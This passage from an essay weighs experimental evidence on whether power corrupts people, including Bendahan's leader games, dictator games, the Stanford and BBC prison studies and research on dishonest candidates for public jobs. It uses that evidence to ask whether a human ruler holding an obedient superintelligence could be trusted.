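In both experiments, leaders who had the fourth choice were more likely to take. Having more followers made a large difference in Switzerland but almost none in Giurge's experiment. Giurge left out fourteen leaders from sessions too small to keep them anonymous, and when she put them back, the effect of the fourth choice was no longer statistically significant in most of her models. She suggested that leaders may take less when they can tell who their followers are. That would fit Byrnes's worry that much of human decency depends on being seen.

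In Bendahan's second experiment, 168 leaders played fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and announced the results. Only about 3 per cent approved of taking. In the first five rounds, every leader had one follower and three choices. In the next five, 72 of the leaders had three followers, and in the last five they also had the fourth choice. The other 96 had one follower and three choices throughout.

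As leaders gained power, their estimated chance of taking in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then 39 per cent. For the other leaders, it stayed close to 14 per cent. Most leaders in both groups had said that a responsible leader would not take. Among them, 47 per cent of the leaders with less power kept to that standard through the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more.

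The researchers had also given the students a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Those who scored high on honesty took less in the early rounds, but honesty made no detectable difference to how much additional power affected them. An honest leader could therefore start out better than most and still get worse as his power grew, which weakens the case for making superhuman power safe by choosing an honest person to hold it. But only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect of honesty.

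Additional power increased taking in leaders with low and high salivary testosterone, but more than twice as fast in those with high testosterone. Mead (2018) proposed that narcissism might explain this difference, particularly the kind that makes people feel entitled to exploit others. If so, gaining power should increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone.

### Did power change them?

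Bendahan and colleagues concluded that Acton was partly right and that power does corrupt. Their leaders did behave worse as they gained power, but power may have revealed dispositions they already had. In the last five rounds, the most a leader could gain by taking rose from one dollar to three, and the largest increase in taking came at exactly that point. A person willing to hurt others for three dollars but not for one would start taking then without having changed.

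Additional followers also made taking look less harmful. When a leader took an extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost the same total but only 20 each. A leader who cared about how badly he hurt any one person would therefore have had less reason to hold back. The researchers mention this and compare it to an official who steals a small amount from each of many taxpayers. They suggest a better test, in which a leader gains followers and choices elsewhere while his choices about one follower stay the same. If he began to treat that follower worse, a bigger prize could not explain it. A further test would be to take the power away and see whether he went back to his old behaviour.

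Some evidence suggests that power affects judgment as well as conduct. Before the leaders in Giurge's experiment decided what to take, they read three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and ranked the considerations that mattered most. Giurge scored them on how much weight they gave to general principles over self-interest or other people's approval. The average score was 39 out of 100, and leaders who knew they would have three followers scored about seven points lower than those who would have one. None of the dilemmas was about the followers or the money. This effect on judgment is closer to what Kant feared, though Giurge found only suggestive evidence that the change in reasoning led anyone to take more.

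*Notes on the Psychology of Power* reproduces the abstract of a 2012 study by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval. They asked people which divisions of money were fair in three games. A week later the same people played the games for money and then answered the questions again. Many changed their views of fairness to match what they had done, mainly those who had behaved more selfishly and had the stronger bargaining position. Yudkowsky's chief makes the same adjustment when he comes to think that the extra wives are a fair reward for his work. Someone who revises his principles after every selfish act will find the next one easier to justify, so a small change could grow. The experiment was too short to show whether it does.

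Bendahan's leaders did not have to worry about losing power, because their followers could not vote, bargain or retaliate, and would not be told who had decided their pay. In that respect, these students had the secure power that Herd thinks would make people kinder, yet many of them took the money. Herd can answer that they still had something to gain, while a ruler with a superintelligence would not. But if he needs that answer, his argument depends on abundance, and removing a ruler's fear is not enough to make the ruler kinder.

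### What people brought with them

The approach-inhibition theory predicts that power will make people act more like themselves, so it should improve the conduct of some. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested this in 2001. They recruited students whose questionnaire answers showed either a communal outlook, responding to other people's needs, or an exchange outlook, keeping track of favours. They gave some students power by seating them in a professor's chair, then asked them to divide a set of tasks between themselves and someone who had not yet arrived. Exchange-minded students in the professor's chair left more of the work to the other person, as MacLellan describes, while communal ones took on more themselves.

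If that result is reliable, it contradicts the claim that power makes everyone worse. It also fits Herd's idea that power would let people act on kindness. But a chair is a very mild form of power. The student in it could not do much to the absent person except leave them some dull work, and being generous took only a little extra effort.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a similar difference in 2012. They asked students to write about an experience of power or about an ordinary day, then let each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Among those who had written about power, students who said that being moral was central to who they were took about 5.5 points, while those to whom it mattered less took about 7.5. DeCelles's team concluded that power frees people to follow the moral identity they already have. Because they used the recall exercise that failed elsewhere, their result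 is weaker evidence than Bendahan's, in which honest people given real power also behaved worse.

The two results may also be compatible. Bendahan's questionnaire asked about honesty, and an honest person may still see nothing wrong with making a choice that the rules allow. Caring about other people, or wanting to be good, may protect someone better than honesty does. Nobody has yet tested that with real money and enough leaders.

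Responsibility could work in the same direction. Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson argued in 2019 that people who hold a real position over subordinates can come to feel responsible for them and treat them better as a result. An earlier experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park supports part of this. They had people play either a professor or a student and exchange emails about a meeting. The professors later remembered more about the exchange than the students did, contrary to the theory that powerful people ignore others. Both studies put people in a recognised job with duties attached, so the findings may not apply to someone who had seized control of the world and had no assigned duties or anyone to remind him of them.

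Some people may use power badly because they feel slighted. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Galinsky told students they would do a business exercise with a partner and gave them roles with high or low prestige. Gizmodo's *A little power corrupts way more than absolute control* reports that students with the title "Worker" chose more demeaning tasks for their partners than those with the title "Idea Producer", and were much more likely, for example, to make a partner bark like a dog three times. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Power Corrupts, Especially When It Lacks Status, New Study Shows*, the researchers reasoned that low status feels threatening and that power frees people to act on that feeling.

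Gizmodo's headline goes too far, because nobody in the experiment had anything like absolute control. But the barking matters because Herd expects cruelty to disappear once a ruler has no use for it, and these students were willing to humiliate a stranger when they gained nothing by it. Herd could reply that they would have behaved better if people had respected them. A ruler with superhuman power could demand signs of respect from everyone, but he might reasonably suspect that people gave them out of fear.

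High positions give people both power over others and control over their own lives. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, a study of people in such positions, attributes antisocial tendencies to the power and not to the control. If this distinction holds, the beneficial part of Herd's proposal is security, which a society could give to everyone without putting anybody in charge of the rest.

Outside the laboratory, a team that included Trevor Foulk followed 108 managers and leaders at work for ten working days. Foulk wrote for the LSE that the team used a psychological exercise to manipulate their sense of power on half of those days. Comparing the same manager on different days helps remove differences in character. But the exercise changed only how powerful the managers felt, and they had the same authority over the same employees every day.

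### Giving when nobody can object

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept what is left. Bendahan's experiments used variations of this game. The standard version is simpler and gives the best measure of how generous people are when the recipient has no say.

In 2011, Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers on such games. On average, dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent divided it equally and 5 per cent gave it all away. The average is far above the 1 per cent or less that Herd's ruler would need to give if the economy grew enormously. But the world would get only one ruler, who might be like the dictators who gave nothing. People who keep ten dollars from a stranger may well feed a neighbour, so these results don't show that a third of humanity would let everyone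 else starve.

Generosity also depends on what else the dictator can do. In 2007 the economist John List gave both players five dollars and let one of them, the dictator, divide another five. About 71 per cent of the dictators gave something. When they could also take one dollar from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything, and when they could take all five, only 10 per cent did. Many took money instead. Some people seem to give to avoid choosing the meanest option, so when they have a meaner option than giving nothing, keeping everything seems reasonable. A ruler with superhuman power could take whatever anyone had, so he might feel generous just for leaving people alone.

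List found, however, that when both players had worked for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took. People apparently respect what somebody else has earned, even when they could take it. That is encouraging while people still earn a living, but less so if machines do all the work and people have only what the machines' owner provides.

Studies cited by Rustichini and Villeval found that people gave less when they were more anonymous, and that they were less fair when the situation obscured how their choice affected the other player. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could create both conditions by hiding his actions from his subjects and not asking the machine how his policies affected them.

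Most dictator games involve small sums, often ten dollars or less, according to Big Think. To test whether higher stakes reduce giving, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked 516 people how much of a lottery prize of 5, 100 or 1,000 euros they would give to charity if they won. People promised a smaller share of the larger prizes, and promises to give away the whole prize disappeared as the stakes rose. But on average they still promised about 20 per cent of the 1,000 euros, roughly 200 euros, and the number who would give exactly half hardly changed. Herd's arithmetic depends on the amount given continuing to rise with wealth, even if the share falls, and it did rise here. But a thousand euros is only about a month's salary for people of the participants' age, so the result is weak evidence about how much someone who owns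 a planet would give.

*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment with the largest gifts. A pair of wealthy donors provided 10,000 dollars for each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. On average, recipients spent more than 6,400 dollars on things that benefited others, including nearly 1,700 dollars given to charity. The researchers asked half of the recipients to report their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups spent similar amounts on others, although the researchers had expected the public group to be more generous.

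This is the best evidence that ordinary people remain generous when a lot of money is at stake, but Big Think reports details that make it less impressive. People had to spend the money within three months and could not save or invest it, which made it harder to keep. The spending counted as benefiting others included shared holidays and dinners that the spender also enjoyed. The public group gave 23 per cent of the money to charity and the private group 15 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Even the private group had to tell the researchers exactly how they spent it. Participants had also applied through the social media channels of TED, the organisation known for its talks, and may have been unusually public-spirited. They had just received a large gift from a stranger and had to account for it, so their position was not much like that of a ruler who answers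 to nobody.

### From an hour to a lifetime

Bendahan's first experiment took about fifteen minutes. The leaders kept whatever money they took, but their power ended with the session. They could not change the rules, and none of them could cost a follower more than about ten dollars. The researchers set the worst possible choice in advance, recorded every decision, and made sure that everyone could go home afterwards. Power in an experiment always has a check on it, because whoever runs the experiment can end it. That check is the most important difference between power in an experiment and superhuman power, and no ethics committee would allow an experiment without it.

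It isn't obvious which way the results would change without the check. The experiments may make people look worse than they are. A student who takes three dollars in a game may think he is just playing the game well, since the researchers offered him the choice and supplied the money. He doesn't know his followers and will never have to look after them, whereas a ruler might grow fond of his people. Knowing that power will end soon can also encourage people to take what they can.

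The experiments may also make people look better than they would after years in power. Participants don't have time to get used to being obeyed, surround themselves with admirers, or lose the friends who would have told them they were wrong. If each selfish decision slightly changes a leader's idea of fairness, fifteen rounds of an experiment will show only the beginning of that change. A ruler might make such decisions for fifty years, or forever if his machines could keep him alive.

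Nor do these results help predict what would happen if a leader went from three followers to eight billion. Going from one follower to three increased taking by about 20 percentage points in the Swiss experiment and by almost nothing in Giurge's. With billions of followers, the effect might level off quickly because a person's wants are limited, or the leader might face new temptations that no one with three followers has had.

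The experiments are more useful against sweeping claims. Of the 67 leaders in Bendahan's second experiment who gained power after saying that a responsible leader would not take, 13 never took anything in the last ten rounds, though they could have profited by taking and had no punishment to fear. Anyone who claims that every human disposition fails must explain why these 13 would have failed later, with more power and more time. The other 54 did take in those rounds, which counts against the claim that most people can be trusted.

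## What the Stanford Prison Experiment does and does not show

In August 1971, Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo had a group of college students run an imitation prison for six days. They decided when other students could eat, sleep and go to the toilet. This was far more power than the leaders had in Bendahan's experiments, where they could anonymously take a few dollars from other people. Textbooks often present the result of Zimbardo's experiment as proof that ordinary people become cruel once they have power over others.

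### Six days in a basement

*Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, by Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, describes an experiment designed to test the common belief that prisons are brutal because brutal people live and work in them. Nobody can test this in a real prison, where the effects of the place are mixed up with the characters of the people, so the researchers built a simulated prison and filled it with ordinary students.

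A newspaper advertisement offered men $15 a day to take part in a psychological study of "prison life". From 75 replies, the researchers chose the 24 men who seemed most stable, most mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour, and randomly assigned each to be a guard or a prisoner. One guard dropped out just before the start and the researchers never called two reserve prisoners, which left eleven guards and ten prisoners.

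The prison was a stretch of basement corridor with three small cells and an unlit closet for solitary confinement. Prisoners stayed there day and night, while guards worked eight-hour shifts in teams of three and then went home. The researchers told the guards to keep reasonable order and forbade them to hit anyone. Guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried wooden batons. Each prisoner wore a chain around one ankle and a numbered smock with no underwear.

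On the first day, the local police arrested the prisoners at home. According to *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* (2018), videos from that day show guards giggling as they told prisoners to take the rules seriously. On the second day the prisoners rebelled. All nine guards then on the rota put the rebellion down, one of them declared the prisoners dangerous, and several became much harsher. The first roll-calls had taken about ten minutes, but some now lasted for hours. Guards made prisoners earn permission to sleep, use the toilet or wear their glasses. On the fifth night, one shift ordered prisoners to simulate sex with one another while the guards shouted insults and laughed.

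The researchers had planned to run the prison for up to two weeks but closed it after six days. By then they had released five prisoners early, four of them for crying, rage and acute anxiety and one for a rash they thought was psychosomatic. In their report, they said they ended the experiment early because of the participants' intense reactions. Zimbardo later gave much of the credit to Christina Maslach, a young psychologist he was dating, who visited on the fifth evening and was appalled.

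The researchers judged that at least a third of the guards, or four of the eleven, had become far more aggressive than anyone would expect in a simulation. Others were strict but kept to the rules, and a few hardly used their power. None of the milder guards ever stopped a harsher one. Judges who watched the videotapes counted 67 insults, 61 of them from guards to prisoners, and only one act of help, between two prisoners. But the team tended to film the more dramatic moments, so these counts may exaggerate how bad a typical hour was.

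Zimbardo's team concluded that the situation had produced the cruelty. Guards and prisoners had not differed significantly on personality tests, and the scores did not predict which guards would be cruel. The team wrote that the guards' later aggression was a natural consequence of wearing the uniform and asserting the power that came with it. They admitted that they had picked men who were much alike, which made differences in character hard to detect.

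### What the researchers asked for

The original report says that the guards received only minimal guidelines. Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, searched Zimbardo's archive at Stanford for a 2018 book and a 2019 article, and found evidence of much more guidance. In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel draw on his work and add their own analysis of a recording.

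Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear, and a sense that "us, the system" controlled the prisoners' lives. David Jaffe, an undergraduate who played the warden, then briefed them for five or six hours. He told them to give orders, not requests, and warned that nobody would learn anything if they did nothing. When a guard worried that some of the "sadisms" might cause problems, Jaffe answered that a health centre was available. Eleven of the 17 prison rules were copied from a simulation Jaffe had run earlier.

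The guidance continued once the prison opened. One guard wrote in his evaluation afterwards that Zimbardo or the warden had told him to take a hard attitude on Wednesday because Tuesday had been lenient. Another wrote to Zimbardo that the warden had supplied "very good sado-creative ideas", such as blowing whistles outside the cells in the middle of the night. Guards who had behaved badly had a reason to blame somebody else, but one man who quit after the orientation because he expected too much harassment had no such reason.

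In the recording, Jaffe meets with a reluctant guard, whom In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* identifies as John Mark. Mark said he was not very tough and would let things cool off if it were up to him. Jaffe told him that every guard had to be a "tough guard" and that the experiment would fall apart if the guards did. He also appealed to Mark's ideals by saying the study could lead to serious reform of the prison system, which both men agreed was rotten. Jaffe used "we", "us" or "our" about once every thirty words, more than twice as often as winning candidates in Australian elections.

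Haslam and colleagues call this identity leadership. On their account, people rarely become cruel just because a role allows it. A leader has to persuade them that he and they belong to the same group, that the group has a noble purpose, and that harshness serves it. One guard's explanation closely fits this account. He thought the experiment was important and that acting like a guard would help find out how people react to real oppression.

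But Mark was still refusing at the end of the meeting. The recording proves that the researchers wanted guards to be tough and pressed for it, but it cannot show that pressure made other guards cruel, because the one man on the tape resisted. The evidence for that comes mostly from what the guards wrote afterwards. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* describes a later test by the psychologist Jared Bartels, who showed new participants the guards' briefing. The participants took it to mean that Zimbardo expected guards to be hostile and oppressive. This result makes the guards' statements more believable, though the test measured only what people thought the briefing meant.

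Research on obedience gives the theory broader support. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Haslam and colleagues drew on Milgram's data and later experiments modelled on his, and report that people were willing to continue only to the extent that they identified with the experimenter and his science. Telling people that the experiment required them to continue also encouraged this identification more than simply ordering them to.

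An Australian study published in 1979 by Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams is more directly relevant, and both sides cite it as support. They set up several mock prisons and had the guards run each one differently. Zimbardo quotes their conclusion that hostility in prisons comes mainly from the regime and not from the personal characteristics of inmates and officers. Haslam's team points out that only authoritarian instructions produced behaviour like Stanford's. Both descriptions can be true, and together they count against the textbook lesson. The guards had authority over prisoners in every version, so that authority cannot explain why only one version produced such behaviour.

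### Who answers an advertisement about prison

Random assignment made the guards and prisoners similar to each other, but both groups had replied to the same advertisement. In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland tested whether its wording affected who volunteered. They recruited students with an advertisement almost identical to the original, for "a psychological study of prison life", and with another that left out "of prison life". Students who answered the prison advertisement scored higher than the others on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

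According to The Psychologist, Carnahan and McFarland suggested that men with similar inclinations could also have weakened one another's restraint and encouraged one another to join in.

The Stanford team can reply that its own tests found nothing unusual. On a general personality inventory covering traits such as trustworthiness and empathy, the average scores of both guards and prisoners fell in the middle fifth of the range for men. This reduces the worry but does not remove it, because the inventory did not cover every trait that Carnahan and McFarland measured. However, Carnahan and McFarland never put their volunteers in a mock prison, so they did not show that the more aggressive ones would have been crueller guards.

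Haney and Zimbardo published a critique of the advertisement study in 2009. In *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied that the Stanford experiment remains a poor model of the power of situations, because people choose many of the situations they enter and are selected by others for some. This objection is weaker for the guards than it would be for a politician. Zimbardo says that none of the volunteers wanted to be a guard, so a wish for power over prisoners does not seem to have drawn these men to the study.

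### How well the defence holds

Zimbardo argued in 2018 that nothing his critics had found changed the study's main conclusion. He said the team never told guards to be brutal, and that Jaffe's request was mild next to the pressure a real warden puts on his staff. That is probably true, but a real guard under such pressure is part of a chain of command, and Zimbardo's defence implies that the students were too. He therefore gives up the claim that the uniform alone was enough to make the guards brutal. He also wrote that the team gave no detailed instructions, which is hard to believe given what Jaffe said in his briefing.

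His better argument is that no guard behaved in a dominant way during the first two shifts, although Jaffe had already asked for toughness, and that the change came with the rebellion. If so, fear of the prisoners changed the guards' behavior when coaching had not. This resembles Seth Herd's explanation of why kings become tyrants. But the guards might also have been waiting for an occasion to do what the researchers had asked, and the rebellion would have given them one.

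Zimbardo also argues that since some guards stayed decent throughout, the cruel ones must have acted on their own initiative. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that the instructions fully determined the guards' behavior, but it damages his own conclusion just as much. The decent guards wore the same uniform and faced the same prisoners, so the situation did not fully determine their behavior either. There were only eleven guards, and their results on the researchers' personality tests differed little, so nobody can say why some were cruel and others decent.

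Dave Eshelman, the cruellest guard by most accounts, later said that he had been playing a part modelled on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*. Many of the other guards gave similar excuses at the time. Zimbardo replies that making prisoners simulate sex goes far beyond playing a tough guard, and he is right that acting does not excuse it, since the prisoners were humiliated either way. But someone who believes he is giving researchers the performance they want is in a different position from someone who is free to do as he likes, so Eshelman's conduct is weaker evidence of how people behave when they have that freedom.

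Doug Korpi, the first prisoner released, has said both that prison was the most upsetting experience of his life and that he faked his breakdown to get out. Zimbardo had a duty to treat the breakdown as real either way. Because Korpi's account has changed so often, neither side should rely much on it. University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (2025) criticizes the study but still states that half the prisoners had nervous breakdowns. In the original report, that half includes the man with the rash. John Mark, who has been more consistent than Korpi, said decades later that Zimbardo had shaped the experiment to fit a conclusion he had already reached.

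Haney (2018) defended the study from his long experience of real prisons. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen its basic lessons play out there, though "not always, and not in exactly the same way". His experience deserves respect, but observing real prisons cannot separate the effects of the place from the characters of the people in it. The 1971 team built an artificial prison for that reason.

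In September 2018 the two camps issued a joint statement (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018) in which they called both the Stanford experiment and a rival British study valid, but the dispute continued. Haslam's team and Le Texier published their articles the next year, Zimbardo and Haney replied, and Le Texier responded to them in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020). *American Psychologist*, which had published the debate, rejected this last paper, partly because of its tone.

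### The guards who would not rule

Two of the critics, Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam, had run the British study in December 2001, and the BBC broadcast it in May 2002. They wanted to test the idea that people in a crowd lose their individual identity and sense of responsibility and so become capable of barbarity. Reicher and Haslam (2006) trace this idea to the French writer Gustave Le Bon. They suspected that a group can also give people standards, and that men who share a uniform may not feel like a group.

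In the BBC Prison Study, Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam built a prison in a television studio and randomly divided 15 men into five guards and ten prisoners, one of whom arrived later. The guards had better food and quarters, the keys, and the authority to punish. As at Stanford, the researchers banned violence. Unlike Zimbardo, who had acted as superintendent, they did not help run the prison or tell the guards how to behave.

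At first, a prisoner who impressed the guards could hope to be promoted to guard. The researchers ended promotions on the third day, and the prisoners began to act together against the regime. The guards never united. Several were uncomfortable with their authority, and they could not agree on when to use it. On the sixth day, some prisoners broke out of their cells, and the guards' rule collapsed.

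Guards and prisoners then agreed to run the place together as a commune. It soon ran into trouble because a few members ignored its rules and the others were unwilling to punish them. Some former guards and former prisoners proposed to take over as new guards and run a much harsher prison, and they asked for black berets and dark glasses. Supporters of the commune had lost confidence in it and showed little will to resist. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day, before the plan took effect.

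These guards were mostly embarrassed by their power over others, which is hard to reconcile with the view that power alone makes people cruel. The men who later wanted to rule harshly volunteered for that role, rather than being assigned it by chance, after watching an attempt at equality fail.

Zimbardo rejects the comparison because the men knew that their families and colleagues would see them on television. This objection is serious because the guards may have held back for fear of looking like bullies. If they did, Byrnes has more reason to worry about a ruler nobody can watch. Zimbardo also tries to discredit the programme by quoting Philip Bimpson, who led the prisoners' rebellion and thought the BBC had exploited everyone for money. But Bimpson also says that the guards lost because they failed to organise themselves and agree on rules, which is very close to Reicher and Haslam's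 explanation.

Neither study deserves much weight alone, because each is closer to a single case than to many independent tests of human nature. At Stanford, the most hostile guard on each shift tended to take the lead and the others copied him, so the eleven guards did not act independently. A different leader on the night shift might have changed the outcome.

### A prison with a superintendent

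The guards in the Stanford experiment always answered to the researchers. They worked scheduled shifts, wrote a report after each one, and knew that violence was forbidden and that the experiment would end within two weeks. One guard decided to keep a prisoner in solitary confinement all night, longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and tried to hide it from the researchers because he thought they were too soft. He would have had no need to hide it if they could not have stopped him.

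Coaching alone does not easily explain his case, because he believed he was going further than his superiors wanted. Haney and colleagues also found that guards often harassed prisoners more when they were alone with them and out of range of the recording equipment, for instance on the way to the toilet. Some of these men behaved worse when they thought nobody in authority could see. This looks like disclosure, and it is the part of the study closest to the question of unchecked power.

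The guards also grew harsher each day after most prisoners had stopped resisting, so fear of another rebellion probably wasn't the only reason. If they had calmed down as they became more secure, Herd could have cited them as an example. But they had only a few days to do so, and the researchers were still encouraging toughness, so the escalation is weak evidence against him.

If identity leadership explains most of the cruelty at Stanford, the guards are a better model for people who carry out a ruler's orders than for a ruler with superhuman power, who would have no warden to please. The guards' behavior suggests that a ruler with a fine-sounding cause could find plenty of decent people to do harm for it, and that an AGI with human social drives might be persuadable in the same way. It is much weaker evidence of what the ruler would choose to do.

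Zimbardo most resembled a ruler in the Stanford experiment. As superintendent, he could have changed the rules or closed the prison on any day. He seems to have meant well, since he hoped to improve prisons, but he let the harassment continue for days after prisoners began to break down. His team admitted in its report that the experimenters became more involved over time and less objective than they should have been. In Stanford Magazine's *The Menace Within*, he recalls that the study made him more aware of his power as a teacher, and that he began deliberately limiting his use of it. His good intentions were not enough to make him stop the experiment until Maslach objected, and she had no authority over him, so ending it depended on his willingness to listen.

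## Who ends up with power

Zimbardo chose his guards at random, but rulers usually have to want power and then defeat others who want it. To test whether that contest favours ruthless people, researchers must measure people's character before they gain power, and some have done this with students who were about to choose a career.

### Cheats who want government jobs

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheat at dice are more likely to want a government job. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private, and paid them more for higher reported numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest student has only about a 1 per cent chance of a total of 173 or more, and 34 per cent of the students reported one. Students whose totals were above the median were 6.3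 percentage points more likely than the rest to prefer government work. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to prefer it.

To test whether cheating at dice for small change is related to abusing an office, Hanna and Wang gave the same dice task to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had checked the nurses' attendance in surprise visits over about two years. Nurses who reported high totals, for which the prize was only sweets, were about 7 percentage points more likely to be missing from work while drawing their pay.

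Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the reverse in Denmark, which often ranks as the world's least corrupt country. In Copenhagen, 862 students of law, economics and political science each guessed the results of 40 dice rolls. They guessed silently, watched the roll, and then reported their guess. Honest guessers are right one time in six, so a surplus of correct guesses indicates how often someone cheated. A student who claims 20 correct guesses out of 40 probably cheated on about 40 per cent of the rolls. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated on 36 per cent of rolls on average, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

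Money explains part of the difference. For these students, starting pay in the Danish public sector is about 5,000 kroner (800 dollars) a month lower than in the private sector. Those who cared most about pay cheated more and wanted private jobs. Barfort and colleagues also asked students which sector they would choose at various levels of pay. As hypothetical public pay rose, more of the cheats chose public jobs, and once it was at least 10,000 kroner a month above private pay, the students who chose public jobs cheated more than those who chose private ones. In India, a dishonest student may expect to collect bribes in a government job. Governments in many corrupt countries also pay better than private employers, and neither study can separate the appeal of bribes from that of higher salaries.

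Barfort's team suggests that Denmark benefits from a virtuous cycle, in which an honest public service attracts honest people who keep it honest. India may have the opposite cycle. Each study covers students in one city and relies mainly on which jobs they said they wanted. The Danish researchers later traced 155 of their students into work and found a gap of about the same size, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

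Even jobs with power over other people can attract good candidates. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) had applicants to the German police play a game in which a partner hands over money and trusts them to return some of it. The applicants returned more than people who had not applied. They were also more willing to spend money on rewarding or punishing other players to enforce cooperation.

These results suggest that much of the bad selection in government comes from what an office offers and how easily its holder can steal. If a country pays its officials modestly and catches those who steal, greedy people will look for other work. It can't do this with superhuman power, because the power itself would be worth more to a greedy person than any job's pay.

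### Whether ruthless people rise

Ruthless people do not seem to rise faster than others once they are inside an organisation. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) traced people who had taken personality tests as students at American universities. About 14 years after the tests, the researchers asked 457 of them in one study and 214 in another how much power they had at work. Those who had been selfish, quarrelsome and manipulative as students had neither more nor less power than others, even in organisations with a combative culture. Those who had been sociable and energetic had more power than average.

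Disagreeable people gained power by intimidating their colleagues, but they seem to have lost as much by being less generous and getting on worse with others. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that Anderson did not think the findings applied directly to elections, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies too. A disagreeable person with an obedient superintelligence could go on intimidating people, and their dislike would no longer weaken him.

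An average over a few hundred employees is also weak evidence about the few people who reach the very top. If 1 per cent of people are dangerous, the larger study included about five of them. A tendency too weak to notice in an office can still have a large effect on who reaches the top. The larger study's margin of error includes correlations between disagreeableness and power of up to about 0.14. If both follow bell curves and the correlation is that large, the most disagreeable 1 per cent of people would hold about 5 per cent of the positions that only one person in a million reaches.

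There is also some evidence that character matters more than position. *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. Dominant people are more likely to gain power, so a researcher who surveyed powerful people could find many cheats and wrongly conclude that their positions made them dishonest.

### How common dangerous people are

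In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) are most worried about a small minority of people with very high levels of the dark triad traits or of sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering). They believe Hitler, Mao and Stalin belonged to this minority. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of their deaths over and over, though watching it made him no safer.

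Malevolent people often crave power, and Althaus and Baumann think they may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. They fear that such a person with an obedient superintelligence could rule permanently, with nobody left to restrain his sadism. They admit that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did enormous harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the worst atrocities better than personality does.

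Estimates of how many people have these traits depend on the measures and criteria used. Psychopathy is not a separate diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual, but clinicians rate it with a checklist based on an interview and the person's records. In a 2021 review, Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 1.2 per cent of adults were psychopathic by that checklist, and 4.5 per cent when they included studies that used questionnaires and other measures. Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder vary widely too. Stinson and colleagues, using a large American interview survey, reported in 2008 that 6.2 per cent of adults had it at some point in their lives. In 2010, Trull and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the same survey and got about 1 per cent.

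The prevalence of sadism is harder to estimate. American psychiatrists listed a sadistic personality disorder in an appendix to their diagnostic manual in 1987 and removed it in 1994, so estimates now come mostly from questionnaires, for which researchers have to decide what score counts as sadistic. A participant in an online debate about who could be trusted with a superintelligence put the figure at very roughly 4 per cent. The same person guessed that, allowing for overlap, about 10 per cent of people are narcissists, sadists or psychopaths.

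None of these figures measures how many people would be dangerous with superhuman power. Many narcissists would probably be satisfied with public honors, and Herd thinks even most psychopaths wish others more good than ill. The clinical figures could also miss the worst people. Althaus and Baumann point out that a diagnosis usually follows a crime or a crisis, and that the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid both. Such people can also lie on a questionnaire, so Althaus and Baumann want tests that a clever liar cannot fool, and suggest asking a candidate's former associates.

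Asking candidates for high office to roll dice and report the results might help identify the dishonest ones. Reported rolls predicted which nurses would skip work, while direct questions about bribery did not. But clever candidates who knew the purpose of the test would report their rolls honestly.

### What selection can and cannot explain

If a fraction p of people are dangerous, and a dangerous person is k times as likely as anyone else to reach supreme power, the share of supreme rulers who are dangerous is pk/(pk + 1 − p). If 1 per cent of people are dangerous and k is ten, that share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.99), or about 9 per cent. If 5 per cent are dangerous and k is still ten, it is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.95), or about 34 per cent.

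Nobody has measured k for supreme power. It could be large even if dangerous people had only a modest advantage at each stage. Someone who is 1.8 times as likely as a rival to win each of four promotions is about ten times as likely to win all four. Anderson's results suggest that ordinary firms give disagreeable people no such advantage on average, but a civil war or a coup might. Drawing rulers by lot would reduce k to one, but the winner of a race to build superintelligence is unlikely to agree to that.

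Herd's estimate of a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the ruler causes something truly horrible fits the first calculation but not the second. The estimate is consistent with tenfold selection as long as only about one person in a hundred is dangerous.

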